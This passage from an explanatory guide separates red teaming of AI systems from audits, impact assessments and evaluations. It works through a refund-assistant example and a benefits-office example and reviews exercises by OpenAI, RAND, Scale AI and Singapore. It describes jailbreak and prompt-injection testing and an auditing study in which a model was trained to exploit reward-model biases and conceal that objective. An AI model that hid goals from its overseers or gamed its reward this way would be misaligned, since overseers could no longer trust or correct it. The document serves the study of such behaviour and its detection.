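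Auditors can get information without relying only on goodwill. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. They also suggest protected channels for whistleblowers and "safe harbours", which would reduce the penalties for a company that finds a violation through auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it. Safe harbours address Wood and Duggan's problem most directly because they make candour less risky for the company, though an engineer could still lose a promotion for being candid.

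The warning is therefore a better argument for keeping the two activities apart than for doing without audits. The shop could let its red team talk freely with the engineers in April, then give the auditor a record of the faults and fixes in September that leaves out who first admitted each fault. If the engineers learned in April that the auditor would read every interview note, the red team would lose much of the benefit of talking with them.

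### Internal audits, three layers and access

Some researchers also use the word "audit" for a company's review of its own work. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed that companies audit their own AI systems throughout development, while they can still change them. Each stage produces documents that together make up the audit report. An internal audit can be independent of the team it examines but not of the company, so outsiders have less reason to rely on it than on an external audit. It happens as early as much red teaming does, but the auditors judge decisions against the organisation's own principles and don't have to act as attackers.

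*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) divides auditing into three layers. Governance audits examine the company that develops a model, model audits examine the model before release, and application audits examine the products built on it. The shop could commission only an application audit, and would have to rely on audits of its supplier for the other two layers. A red team doesn't keep to these layers, so if the assistant resists every trick, the testers will try the payment software next.

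Auditors and red teams also need different kinds of access. A red team should have the access its adversary would have, while an auditor should have enough to check the claim under examination. For example, an auditor confirming that a person approved every large refund must see approval records that customers can't reach. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors can't be thorough if they can only send a model questions and read the replies. They want auditors to be able to examine the model's internal workings and see information about how the developer built and tested it.

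### Assurance levels for frontier developers

Most outside evaluators still had only that question-and-answer access when Brundage and colleagues published their proposal in January 2026. OpenAI had already adopted Brundage's 2020 definition of red teaming. The new proposal covers developers of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable ones. It sets out four assurance levels to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, though its cost figures are loose estimates.

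| Level | Time and cost | Access | Use of red teaming | What could escape the auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, plus some internal information | Limited | Differences between the company's documents and its practice |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Extensive and targeted | Undisclosed systems, long-running concealment |
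| 3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | None listed separately | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, with unannounced inspections | Attacks on the verification systems themselves | Evasion techniques nobody has thought of |

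Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought the top two levels were not yet feasible.

The first level is barely an audit in the sense used here. In Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for it, the auditors spend three weeks testing a system and find no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An evaluator or a red team could have written that. The sample for the second level reads more like an auditor's work because the auditors have reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a first-level engagement wouldn't qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields, but argue that it is still better evidence than a company's self-assessment.

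They also want auditors to examine whole companies. An auditor can assess one product correctly but misjudge the company's overall risk if a riskier internal tool goes unexamined. If the shop had one assistant for customers with a $100 cap and another for staff with a $1,000 cap, an audit of only the customer assistant would miss the risk from the staff one.

### Laws that require outside audits

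Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

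The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on auditors' access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results. Developers must also write and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, so an auditor checking compliance with it will be using criteria that the developer largely wrote. This is a possible weakness because a vague framework would be easy to follow. The annual schedule is another concern, since Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

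California and Virginia have moved toward regulating AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition reports that one new California law asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for AI auditors, while another creates a registry and bars unregistered people from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's legislature ordered a study of how to license them. Calling a service an "audit" will therefore have legal consequences in California, and an unregistered supplier may have a reason to sell similar work as "red teaming".

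Other proposals would go further. A California bill, the Assure Act, would put outside safety auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). At the federal level, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive endorsed a plan to require third-party safety reviews.

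These measures don't settle what auditors should assess. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes effective assessment of AI as an unsolved technical and policy problem, with little agreement about the key risks or how they might arise. An accountant can compare a company's books with established accounting rules, but an auditor of catastrophic risk may have to use criteria that experts still dispute. If those criteria are poor, gathering evidence carefully won't correct the problem.

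### Red team findings as audit evidence

An auditor can use a red team, but red teaming and auditing are still different activities. Brundage and colleagues include red teaming among the audit methods at their first two levels, and some criteria would be hard to audit without it.

Suppose the bank's criterion is that the fraud desk must catch at least 80 percent of false claims over $50 within a day. The auditor can't check this from the shop's ordinary records, which identify only the frauds that somebody noticed. So the auditor has a red team pose as dishonest customers throughout October, without warning the fraud desk. The team makes 40 false claims over $50, changing its story whenever the assistant turns it down, and the desk catches 22 of them within a day. That is 55 percent, so the auditor concludes that the shop doesn't meet the criterion.

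Before using the figure, the auditor still has to check whether the team attacked the version that customers use, whether the shop's logs contain all 40 claims or someone removed the embarrassing ones, and whether anyone had warned the fraud desk. The red team supplies the evidence, but the auditor decides whether it is sound and signs the conclusion.

If the desk had caught 36 of the 40 claims, the auditor could have reported that the desk met the criterion against this team. The report would also need to describe the adversary the team simulated.

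### Auditing the red team

An auditor can also check whether red teaming took place as claimed. Suppose the shop's supplier says six people red teamed the assistant in June for 40 hours each, with the $100 cap in place, and that its engineers fixed all nine serious faults. The auditor checks each claim. The testers' logs show 150 hours, not the 240 claimed. The auditor confirms from the version number that the cap was in place. When the auditor has someone repeat the nine attacks on the current assistant, two still work.

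The auditor would conclude that the supplier overstated both the effort and the repairs. This is useful to the bank, but it doesn't establish how secure the assistant is. Even if every claim had been true, the bank would have known only that the supplier described its red teaming honestly, because six competent people could have spent 240 hours imitating the wrong adversary.

At the second assurance level, auditors would rerun a sample of a company's internal evaluations to verify that it conducted them as described. Red teaming is harder to verify this way. An auditor can repeat a successful attack but can't recreate the search that led to it, because different testers would try different approaches. The auditor has to rely on records made during the search.

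Feffer and colleagues' list of questions for organisers would be a good starting point for deciding what to record. The questions cover which version the team tested and with which safeguards, who was on the team and why, and whether the team's resources realistically matched the adversary's. They also cover how much time, computing power and money the exercise used, and who is responsible for the fixes. Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises and found no standard for reporting such details, so an auditor may discover that nobody recorded them.

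Whoever ran the red team shouldn't audit it, because they would be reviewing their own work. A supplier that runs a red team exercise can't also provide an independent audit of that exercise.

### "Alignment auditing"

AI researchers also use "audit" for work that has little to do with standards or outside assurance. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in a team led from Anthropic, studied whether people can discover a goal that a model is hiding. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes their method as an "auditing game". A red team trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers during training, and not to reveal that it was doing so. Blue teams that hadn't been told this then examined the model's behaviour, internal workings and training data.

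Several blue teams identified the hidden objective. Their success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed. The planted objective was a positive control, so the researchers knew this team had missed something.

This work is closer to red teaming than to an audit on the four questions. The adversary is the model, which may be working against the people who rely on it, and the search is meant to protect those people. It can take place in a laboratory before release. Its purpose is to uncover a goal that nobody has specified in advance, so the investigators follow up whatever looks suspicious. They have no standard to compare the model with, and no outside party is waiting for their opinion. The match with red teaming is imperfect because the blue teams were hunting an adversary instead of playing one. A buyer might also expect the colours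 in the game to be reversed, since the red team hid the problem and the blue teams searched for it.

*AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing "alignment auditing" techniques on models with hidden behaviours, still uses the name, and OpenAI uses the word similarly in "adversarial auditing". If a supplier tells the shop that its model has passed an alignment audit, the shop should ask who looked for hidden goals, what access they had, and whether they had ever found a planted goal. It should also ask whether the investigators were independent of the developer, which the word "audit" doesn't guarantee here.

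## Telling red teaming from an impact assessment

Customers who write poor English might give up on refunds the shop owes them, even if an auditor confirms that the shop's staff approved every refund over $100 and a red team fails to steal anything. To foresee that harm, someone has to ask before launch how the assistant will change the way the shop treats people, which is the purpose of an impact assessment.

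Public offices have more reason than shops to assess a system's impact, because people can't take their claims elsewhere. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week and plans to have a foundation model read the documents. The office would pay a claim the day after the model marks it "complete", while a claim marked "needs checking" would join a queue for staff.

### The steps of an impact assessment

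The assessors start by describing the planned use, including what happens after the model answers. "A model that reads claim documents" would be too narrow a description because it leaves out the queue of claims for the office's staff, who can check 120 a week.

Next, the assessors identify who will be affected. They find that 100 of the 1,000 claimants each week have worked for several employers in the past year, and that these people's payslips often show conflicting dates. The assessors consult some of these claimants, the checking staff and a local advice charity. The charity might tell them that people with several short jobs rarely have savings, which they could not learn from the claim forms.

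The assessors also need to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. When they try the model on old claims, it marks 60 of every 100 claims from people with several employers for checking, and 90 of every 900 from everyone else. That makes 150 a week, so the queue will grow by 30 claims each week. After 20 weeks it will hold 600 claims, or five weeks' work. A claimant with several employers will then have a 60 percent chance of waiting five weeks for money, compared with 10 percent for other claimants. A wait that long can cause someone without savings to miss a rent payment.

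The office could avoid this by hiring more staff, keeping its old process, or accepting a single statement from the tax authority instead of many payslips. If the single statement cut marked claims in the first group from 60 to 20, the weekly total would fall to 110 and staff could keep up. A manager with the authority to stop the project then decides what to do and records the reasons. After launch, the office reviews the assessment by comparing the two groups' waiting times every month, since staff may leave or the number of claims may rise.

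### Why a red team would miss the delay

Suppose the office skips the assessment and hires a red team. The testers pose as fraudsters and try to get false claims paid, read other people's files and make the model insult claimants. Every attempt fails, so the office can truthfully report an attack success rate of zero.

The delay builds up too slowly for the testers to notice. If they work during the first two weeks after launch, they see a queue of no more than 60 claims, or half a week's work. The summary of the RAND Europe workshop listed chronic risks like this one among red teaming's limitations.

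The harm also comes from correct outputs. The payslips in the marked claims do disagree, so the testers have no wrong answer to report. A model evaluation could show part of the problem by comparing how often the model marks claims from each group.

Finally, the harm depends on the institution. If the office had enough staff to check 150 claims a week, the model could give the same answers without creating a growing queue. Testers whose boundary includes only the model can't see how many people work in the back office. With a wider boundary, they could find out from staff rotas and waiting times, but that wouldn't involve an attack.

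### What the assessors would miss

An impact assessment has the opposite weakness, because assessors can only plan for harms they can imagine. Suppose the benefits office does the assessment, accepts the tax statements and launches with a manageable 110 checks a week. A red team then discovers that if a claimant withdraws a claim and resubmits it with different figures, the office's software keeps the "complete" mark from the first version. A fraudster could use this to get a false claim paid the next day.

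The assessors had no reason to foresee the flaw, which comes from the way two pieces of software work together. Even an expert who had read the plans might have missed it. The red team found it by trying things and following up whatever looked odd.

The obvious fix is to send every resubmitted claim to the staff. If there are 40 of these a week, the staff's weekly total rises from 110 to 150, and the queue starts growing by 30 a week again. People with several employers may resubmit more often than others because they have more documents to correct. The security fix could therefore bring back the delay that the assessors had prevented. The office should update its impact assessment before it acts on the red team's report.

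### Canada's questionnaire

Governments can help assessors by telling them what to ask. Canada requires federal departments to complete an online questionnaire before they use automated systems to make or support administrative decisions. The official guide, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, describes 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it.

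The risk questions carry up to 169 points. Up to 55 of these depend on the data the system uses, and up to 52 depend on its effects. The questions about effects include how the system affects people's rights, health and income, how long the effects last and whether the department can reverse them. The project's score, as a percentage of the maximum, places it at one of four levels, from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact). The level determines which precautions the department must take, such as the type of peer review and how far humans take part in decisions.

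A department that earns at least 80 percent of the points for reducing risk can take 15 percent off its risk score. If the benefits office had 90 risk points, it would score 53 percent, which is Level III. The deduction would lower that to 76.5 points, or 45 percent, which is Level II.

Consultation counts for little in this calculation. It is worth only 10 of the 77 points for reducing risk, so a department could score nothing for consultation and still earn the deduction with the other 67, which are 87 percent of the total. Departments must consult their own lawyers in any case, but lawyers are unlikely to know how five weeks without money affects a family.

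The rule for unknown answers is a more serious weakness. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments that don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is strict for questions about precautions, because the department loses points, but lenient for questions about risk. An office that has never compared waiting times could get a lower risk score than one that compared them and found a problem.

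A department completes the questionnaire when design begins, and again before the system goes into use, to check that the answers match what it built. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish the final results before putting a system into use, and to update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The guide's reason for these reviews, which would apply to any forecast, is that the risks are "difficult to fully anticipate" while a system is still in development.

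The questionnaire also covers the risk that people will exploit the system. A red team's findings would be much better evidence on that point than an official's guess.

### A completed Canadian assessment

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a system similar to the one in the benefits office example. It was designed to sort recalculations of Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment benefit. New information about old claims generated about 300,000 recalculations a year, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department planned to have a model predict whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that staff could close the unchanged cases and concentrate on the others. The model was a random forest, a conventional statistical method, not a foundation model, but the assessment raises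 the same issues.

The department rated the project Level I. It had consulted its own policy, legal, privacy, data and communications staff but nobody outside the federal government. It answered that the claimants were not particularly vulnerable, which is debatable for people who have lost their jobs. It also answered that it had not analysed the data for differences by gender and other characteristics. It used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to explain why the effects would be reversible and why they would have little impact on people's rights or dignity.

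Employment and Social Development Canada identified the worst case, in which the model marks a claim "no change" when the claimant should get more money. It reported that the model identified unchanged claims at a rate of 90 percent, which is ambiguous. If it means that 90 percent of the claims marked "no change" really needed none, closing 100,000 of them would leave 10,000 errors, some of them underpayments. If it means that the model finds 90 percent of the unchanged claims, the figure doesn't measure how many underpaid people the model misses.

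To catch such errors, staff would check a random sample of the claims marked "no change", and anyone who asked about their file would get a recalculation. However, people who don't know the department has underpaid them have little reason to ask. The plan may still have been better than leaving everyone in the backlog, but the published answers don't contain enough information to tell.

A mistaken Level I rating is also less likely to be corrected, because the department didn't need a peer review at that level. For Levels II to IV, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) recommends including people from affected groups in consultations on peer review where possible. A department that underestimates its system's effects can therefore avoid hearing from the people most likely to point this out.

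### European and international rules

The EU's AI Act will require public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the effects of high-risk AI on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Recital 96*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, also gives banks and insurers as examples. A public benefits office that used AI to help decide claims would probably have to do this assessment.

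In its original wording, European Commission's *Article 27* requires an organisation to describe, before first use:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific harms those groups may suffer
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints

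The organisation then has to send the results to a regulator. The article itself does not require it to consult the people affected.

This duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act that year, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the relevant high-risk systems.

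Organisations outside these laws can use ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO, 2025), an international standard with guidance on assessing how an AI system and its foreseeable uses may affect individuals, groups and society. The guidance covers the system's whole life.

Security manuals such as OWASP's also use "impact assessment" to mean an estimate of the damage from a successful attack. If a red team broke into the benefits office's database, the testers would work out how many people's bank details a thief could copy and whether the thief could redirect payments. Because that estimate starts from an attack, it wouldn't cover a delay that nobody caused on purpose. To avoid confusion, a buyer who needs the other kind of assessment could specify "a forecast of effects on claimants, completed before launch" in the contract.

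### Using red teaming beside an impact assessment

In their policy brief, Friedler and colleagues recommend using red teaming together with impact assessments, outside audits and public consultation. They think red teaming works best when everyone can agree on what counts as a failure and when the organisation has already committed money and staff to fixing what the testers find. It works badly when people dispute the desired outcome. For example, everyone will agree that the system failed if testers extract a claimant's bank details, but people may disagree about whether it is unfair for one group to wait three weeks longer than another, and more testing won't resolve that disagreement.

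Friedler and colleagues also warn against treating red teaming as "a seal of approval", because it can only assess a system on the tests that people ran. The benefits office's attack success rate of zero would be accurate, but a minister would be wrong to cite it as proof that the system treated claimants well.

Their observations at DEF CON in 2023 show how the choice of tests limits what anyone can find. The organisers set 21 challenges in advance, and judges accepted about half of all submissions as successful. In the most popular challenge, which drew more than 2,000 submissions, participants got a model to reveal a hidden credit card number more than 1,000 times. But a participant who discovered a new kind of harm had no challenge to submit it under. Some participants thought this restriction meant the event was not red teaming.

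Friedler and colleagues are more hopeful about exercises that outsiders can join and whose results the organisers disclose. They think such exercises can reveal failures that nobody expected. Outsiders might well discover the resubmitted claims, but they are less likely to discover the delay, because they won't see the queue grow if they spend only a day with the model.

### Whether to widen red teaming

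Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf, who worked on the 2023 brief, later helped write the 2025 report that favours a broad practice of red teaming. In it, Singh and colleagues cite research on how routine practices contributed to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Red teams in the military and in computer security often question such routines. In the benefits office, a red team free to do the same might ask why there were only enough staff for 120 checks a week.

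In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024), Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues compare red teaming with the early years of content moderation on social media. Platforms first relied on their own engineers and other employees to judge what was harmful, and often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced. Gillespie and colleagues expect AI companies to repeat the mistake unless red teaming becomes more inclusive. They also note that testers can play well-meaning people, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who asks for diet advice.

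Supporters of a wider practice of red teaming sometimes cite this essay by Gillespie and colleagues, but it calls mainly for more research on how companies do red teaming, who does it and how it affects them. It draws on the writers' earlier work and reports no new study. Its concern for testers is relevant to anyone planning an impact assessment, because red teaming affects the people who do it. Testers may have to spend weeks thinking like a harasser or a trafficker, and the writers warn that testers who act against their own values could suffer lasting distress. They are also sceptical of organisers who conclude that an event was safe because nobody used the therapists on call.

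The best recent evidence about what red teaming overlooks comes from 22 interviews that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues published in 2026. Twenty participants treated red teaming as a search for prompts that worked, and the other two as detecting inappropriate content. Nineteen studied only single exchanges, in which a person sends one message and the model replies once. Participants rarely asked whom a risk would affect, and none had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science. One participant building a set of prompts about social stigmas kept only those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States.

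Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend that red teamers design tests around particular communities, define harms with experts in the relevant field, and assess whole conversations, because individually harmless steps can add up to harm. Their sample limits how far the findings apply. Fifteen participants were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so a company that tests its own product may pay more attention to its users. But many people reuse public collections of test prompts, and in doing so adopt the original researchers' ideas of harm.

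These findings are a good reason to improve red teaming, but they don't show that it can replace an impact assessment. If the benefits office's testers held longer conversations and worked with an expert on insecure employment, they would probably find more faults in the model. They still wouldn't measure waiting times over 20 weeks or have the authority to change which documents the office accepts. People who, like Khlaaf, prefer to keep the tools separate can also argue that a team asked to study fraud, staffing and poverty in one exercise may study all of them badly.

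Supporters of a wider practice are right that a separate impact assessment can become a form that officials complete without talking to anyone outside, as the Canadian example shows. A red team with broad terms might at least ask awkward questions. But the office could solve this problem by doing the assessment properly.

Singh and colleagues criticise public red teaming events for letting people test only systems that companies have already built. Gillespie and colleagues add that asking marginalised people to demonstrate how a system mistreats them can become exploitative. If the benefits office wants help from people with several employers, it should therefore consult them while it can still change or drop the plan, and pay them for their time.

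## Sorting real exercises and writing a scope statement

The organisers of the six exercises below either called them red teaming or used red teaming to produce the results. Each needs the same four checks: whose role the testers played, what they were protecting, when and where they worked, and what the result was for.

### OpenAI's experts and GPT-4

OpenAI had 50 outside experts test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each before releasing it in 2023. Feffer and colleagues report that the company worked in rounds and used early results to decide which risks to examine next. Expert teams like this one had fewer limits on time and computing than crowdworkers. OpenAI published some examples of harmful behaviour but not the full set of attacks.

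OpenAI's exercise as a whole had no adversary. It fits well with how Singh and colleagues describe most red teaming of generative AI, which has four steps: gather critical thinkers, give them the system, invite them to bring out undesirable behaviour, then use the evidence to fix the model and test later ones. An organiser could complete all four steps without deciding whose role the testers are playing.

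OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 took place before release to find risks, improve the model and protect the public rather than the company's own property. It was mostly expert stress testing and capability discovery, which found, for example, that GPT-4 could encrypt some text. Any expert who posed as a criminal and kept trying to get past a refusal was red teaming. But OpenAI used one name for all the work, so a reader can't tell how many of the 500 to 2,000 hours were spent on red teaming.

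### RAND's study of biological attack planning

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports the RAND study that Ee and colleagues gave as an example of adversary simulation. Twelve groups of three researchers played attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one group had only the internet, and each of the other two also had a different language model. Access was assigned at random. The groups had seven weeks to write a plan, with at most 80 hours' work per person. Three extra groups with other mixes of skills brought the total to 15, though Ee and colleagues give it as 14.

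Each scenario specified the attackers' aims, resources, location and intended victims. One group was a doomsday cult and another was a private military company. Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the finished plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored each plan independently, met to hear the reasons for the lowest and highest scores, and then scored it again. A plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, so a plan rated 1 on one and 9 on the other got 3, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 5.

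Plans from the internet-only groups averaged 3.52, and plans from groups with a language model averaged 3.30. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time. No plan scored high enough to count as satisfactory.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Its published statistics imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so it could have missed a real improvement of three-quarters of a point. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. For that model, the result reflects its safeguards as much as its knowledge. Walsh (2024) argued soon afterwards that nobody should treat the findings as conclusive.

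This case combines red teaming and model evaluation. Each group was a red team because it pursued a named adversary's goal for weeks and changed its approach when something failed. The comparison between groups was a controlled experiment, which belongs to model evaluation. The exercise protected the public, used models from the summer of 2023 on a secure network, and was meant to inform policy.

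The study's two parts had conflicting requirements. Two of the extra groups, which had little experience of biology or language models, averaged 1.69. The third, made up of people skilled at getting round safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all, although only four specialists scored its plan, without the joint discussion that had lowered other scores. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was in a group probably mattered more than whether it had a model. They suggested using more groups with more uniform skills, which would help the experiment, but also warned against standardising red teams too far, since real attackers are varied and inventive.

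The finding should not be applied to current models. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. This developer's assessment addresses a somewhat different question and does not repeat RAND's experiment, but it points to a much higher risk than RAND found in 2023.

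### Scale AI's cyber misuse test

Scale AI sells red teaming to AI developers, businesses and governments. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains the company's method and reports a test it ran in September 2026. Scale sent 1,849 human-written prompts to six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. An AI judge counted a reply as a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on.

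The worst model, which is open-weight, gave violating responses to 44 percent of the prompts (about 814). Every closed model from a leading developer had a rate under 16 percent, and the best two were under 1 percent (at most 18 prompts).

This test was a benchmark with hostile content. Each prompt was a single message, so testers could not follow up on a reply that nearly helped. The prompts imply attackers who target computer systems, but the categories describe techniques rather than any particular attacker's aims and resources. The test compared the models available in September and was meant to protect the attackers' potential victims. A model that refused every prompt would have received a perfect score, although Oathout and colleagues also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

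Most of the article describes something closer to red teaming. Before a model's release, people with offensive security skills try to get the model to help them attack a system. Graders decide how harmful each request is before they read the reply, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then judge how much the user would still have to supply to cause harm. A working scanner counts as a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target.

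Oathout and colleagues advise scoring whole conversations, because attackers split a job into pieces that look harmless. They also advise testing models as coding agents that can run what they write. The test behind the percentages used 1,849 single messages and did neither, so it can't show how the models would do against the attackers the article describes. A buyer who liked the article should ask Scale for the service rather than this test.

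### Singapore's challenges on bias and data leakage

In November and December 2024, IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, ran a red teaming challenge with the AI auditing organisation Humane Intelligence because it believed no single organisation could test models across many languages and cultures. More than 350 people from nine countries looked for stereotypes in four language models, in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). A newspaper story on Magzter reports that the models gave racially and culturally offensive answers in English and eight Asian languages, including Hindi, Chinese and Malay.

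The challenge protected people whom the models might demean. A biased model could harm them without any attacker, for instance if an employer used it to screen job applications. The models were already complete, and the organisers wanted developers to learn about blind spots and fix them. These answers make the challenge a public stress test. A participant who played a propagandist looking for ethnic insults would have been red teaming, but the task didn't require anyone to play such a role.

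Giving the exercise a different name doesn't make its findings less valuable. The organisers needed participants who spoke the right languages more than participants who could think like attackers. Even a hostile team of engineers in California would probably have missed an insult that a Malay speaker notices at once.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a later round on a different subject, data leakage from applications built on generative AI. More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries took part. This subject suits red teaming better, because it is easy to identify someone who wants another person's records and to check whether they got them. But an application can also leak data to an honest user who asks an ordinary question, so the new round was red teaming to the extent that participants acted as someone trying to steal data.

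### OpenAI's system card of October 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a system card for the models that ChatGPT's paying and non-paying users received on 7 October. Its robustness tests cover jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, and prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions for the model to obey. The results appear in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* (鲍), a Chinese news report on the card.

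In the jailbreak tests, attackers could adapt over several turns of conversation. Both new models resisted more attacks than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget (the amount of effort an attacker was allowed). Reporting several budgets is good practice because a model that resists one attempt may fail after fifty.

OpenAI used an automated red teaming method called GPT-Red to test for prompt injection. Sol scored 97.13 percent and Luna 95.80 percent against attacks delivered through planted text. On a test of whether the models gave priority to the right instructions, Sol scored 99.99 percent and Luna 99.79 percent. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models to resist attacks. If the test attacks resembled those used in training, the scores may partly reflect familiarity, and a new attacker could succeed more often.

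Other parts of the card are ordinary evaluations. For example, Sol scored 0.980 for safe responses to prompts about severe biological and chemical threats, up from 0.954 for its predecessor. The comparison shows progress on a set of questions and involves no search.

The robustness tests therefore combined red teaming with evaluation. The tests with adaptive attackers were red teaming, with a malicious user or someone who plants text as the adversary. The comparison with the older model was an evaluation. Together they protected users and third parties and checked whether the new safeguards worked. OpenAI separated red teaming from evaluation more clearly for GPT-6 Astra, a related model. It ran regression tests to check that old jailbreaks no longer worked, then ran new rounds of automated red teaming with its latest attackers.

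| Exercise | Adversary | Protected | When and where | Purpose | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 experts, 2023 | None for the whole exercise | The public | Before release, in rounds | Find risks, improve the model | Mostly stress testing and capability discovery |
| RAND, 2024 | Attackers in four scenarios | The public | Secure network, 2023 models | Inform policy | Red teams inside a controlled experiment |
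| Scale AI, 2026 | Implied cyber attackers | Their victims | Single messages, September models | Compare models | Benchmark; the service it advertises includes red teaming |
| Singapore, 2024 | None required | People the models might demean | Finished models, nine countries | Reveal blind spots | Public stress test |
| Singapore, 2026 | Possibly a data thief | People whose data an application holds | Applications, not just models | Find leaks | Red teaming where participants played the thief |
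| OpenAI's card, 2026 | Malicious users, people who plant text | Users and third parties | New models against automated attackers | Check safeguards | Red teaming inside an evaluation |

### A scope statement for the refund assistant

The organisers of all six exercises made choices that a reader has to reconstruct. The online shop can avoid this by writing down its choices before anyone starts. A good basis is the list by Feffer and colleagues, which has questions to settle before, during and after the exercise. One of the early questions is whether the organisers want to illustrate a few weaknesses, look for a broad range of them, or assess the risk of a single weakness. The shop wants the last of these.

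The list has no direct question about who the adversary is or which decision depends on the result, so the statement below adds both.

| Item | What the shop has agreed |
|---|---|
| Adversary | A customer with one ordinary account and one free evening, who has read tips on social media and wants refunds for goods never returned |
| Thing protected | Refund money, which the shop owns |
| Boundary | The assistant, its instructions, the refund tool, the order records and the fraud desk, but not the payment company or other customers' accounts |
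| Version | The version planned for launch, with the $100 cap in place. Engineers change nothing until the test ends |
| Access | The chat window and one account per tester, with a few past orders. No refund policy, staff login or programming interface. Testers may use any free website or chatbot |
| Testers | Ten people from an outside firm who have never seen the refund policy. Their pay doesn't depend on what they find |
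| Time | 7 to 18 September, four hours per tester and 40 in total. Testers work alone and don't share discoveries |
| Who knows | The head of operations and the shop's lawyer, but not the fraud desk |
| Success criterion | A refund reaches a tester's account for goods the tester kept. Someone outside the team checks the payment log. A promised refund doesn't count |
| Records | Every message and reply, with times, and every alert the fraud desk received |
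| Who sees the findings | The head of operations, the engineers and the fraud desk see everything within three days. The bank gets a summary after the repairs |
| Decision | The head of operations decides whether to launch on 1 October. If the testers get more than $500, or the fraud desk misses more than half of their successful attempts, the shop postpones the launch and lowers the cap |
| Repairs | The lead engineer is responsible. Someone else then repeats every attack that worked |

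The 40 hours are split into ten evenings because the adversary has only one evening. A single expert working for 40 hours would represent a much more patient adversary. The split also gives the shop ten separate trials instead of one, provided the testers don't talk to each other.

Ten trials are still few, so if all ten testers fail, the shop can say with 95 percent confidence only that no more than about 26 percent of such customers would succeed. This assumes that the testers are as able and motivated as real cheats. The ban on sharing also makes the test less realistic, because real cheats post what worked. If the shop worries about that, it should run a second round in which new testers start with the first round's discoveries, and report the two results separately.

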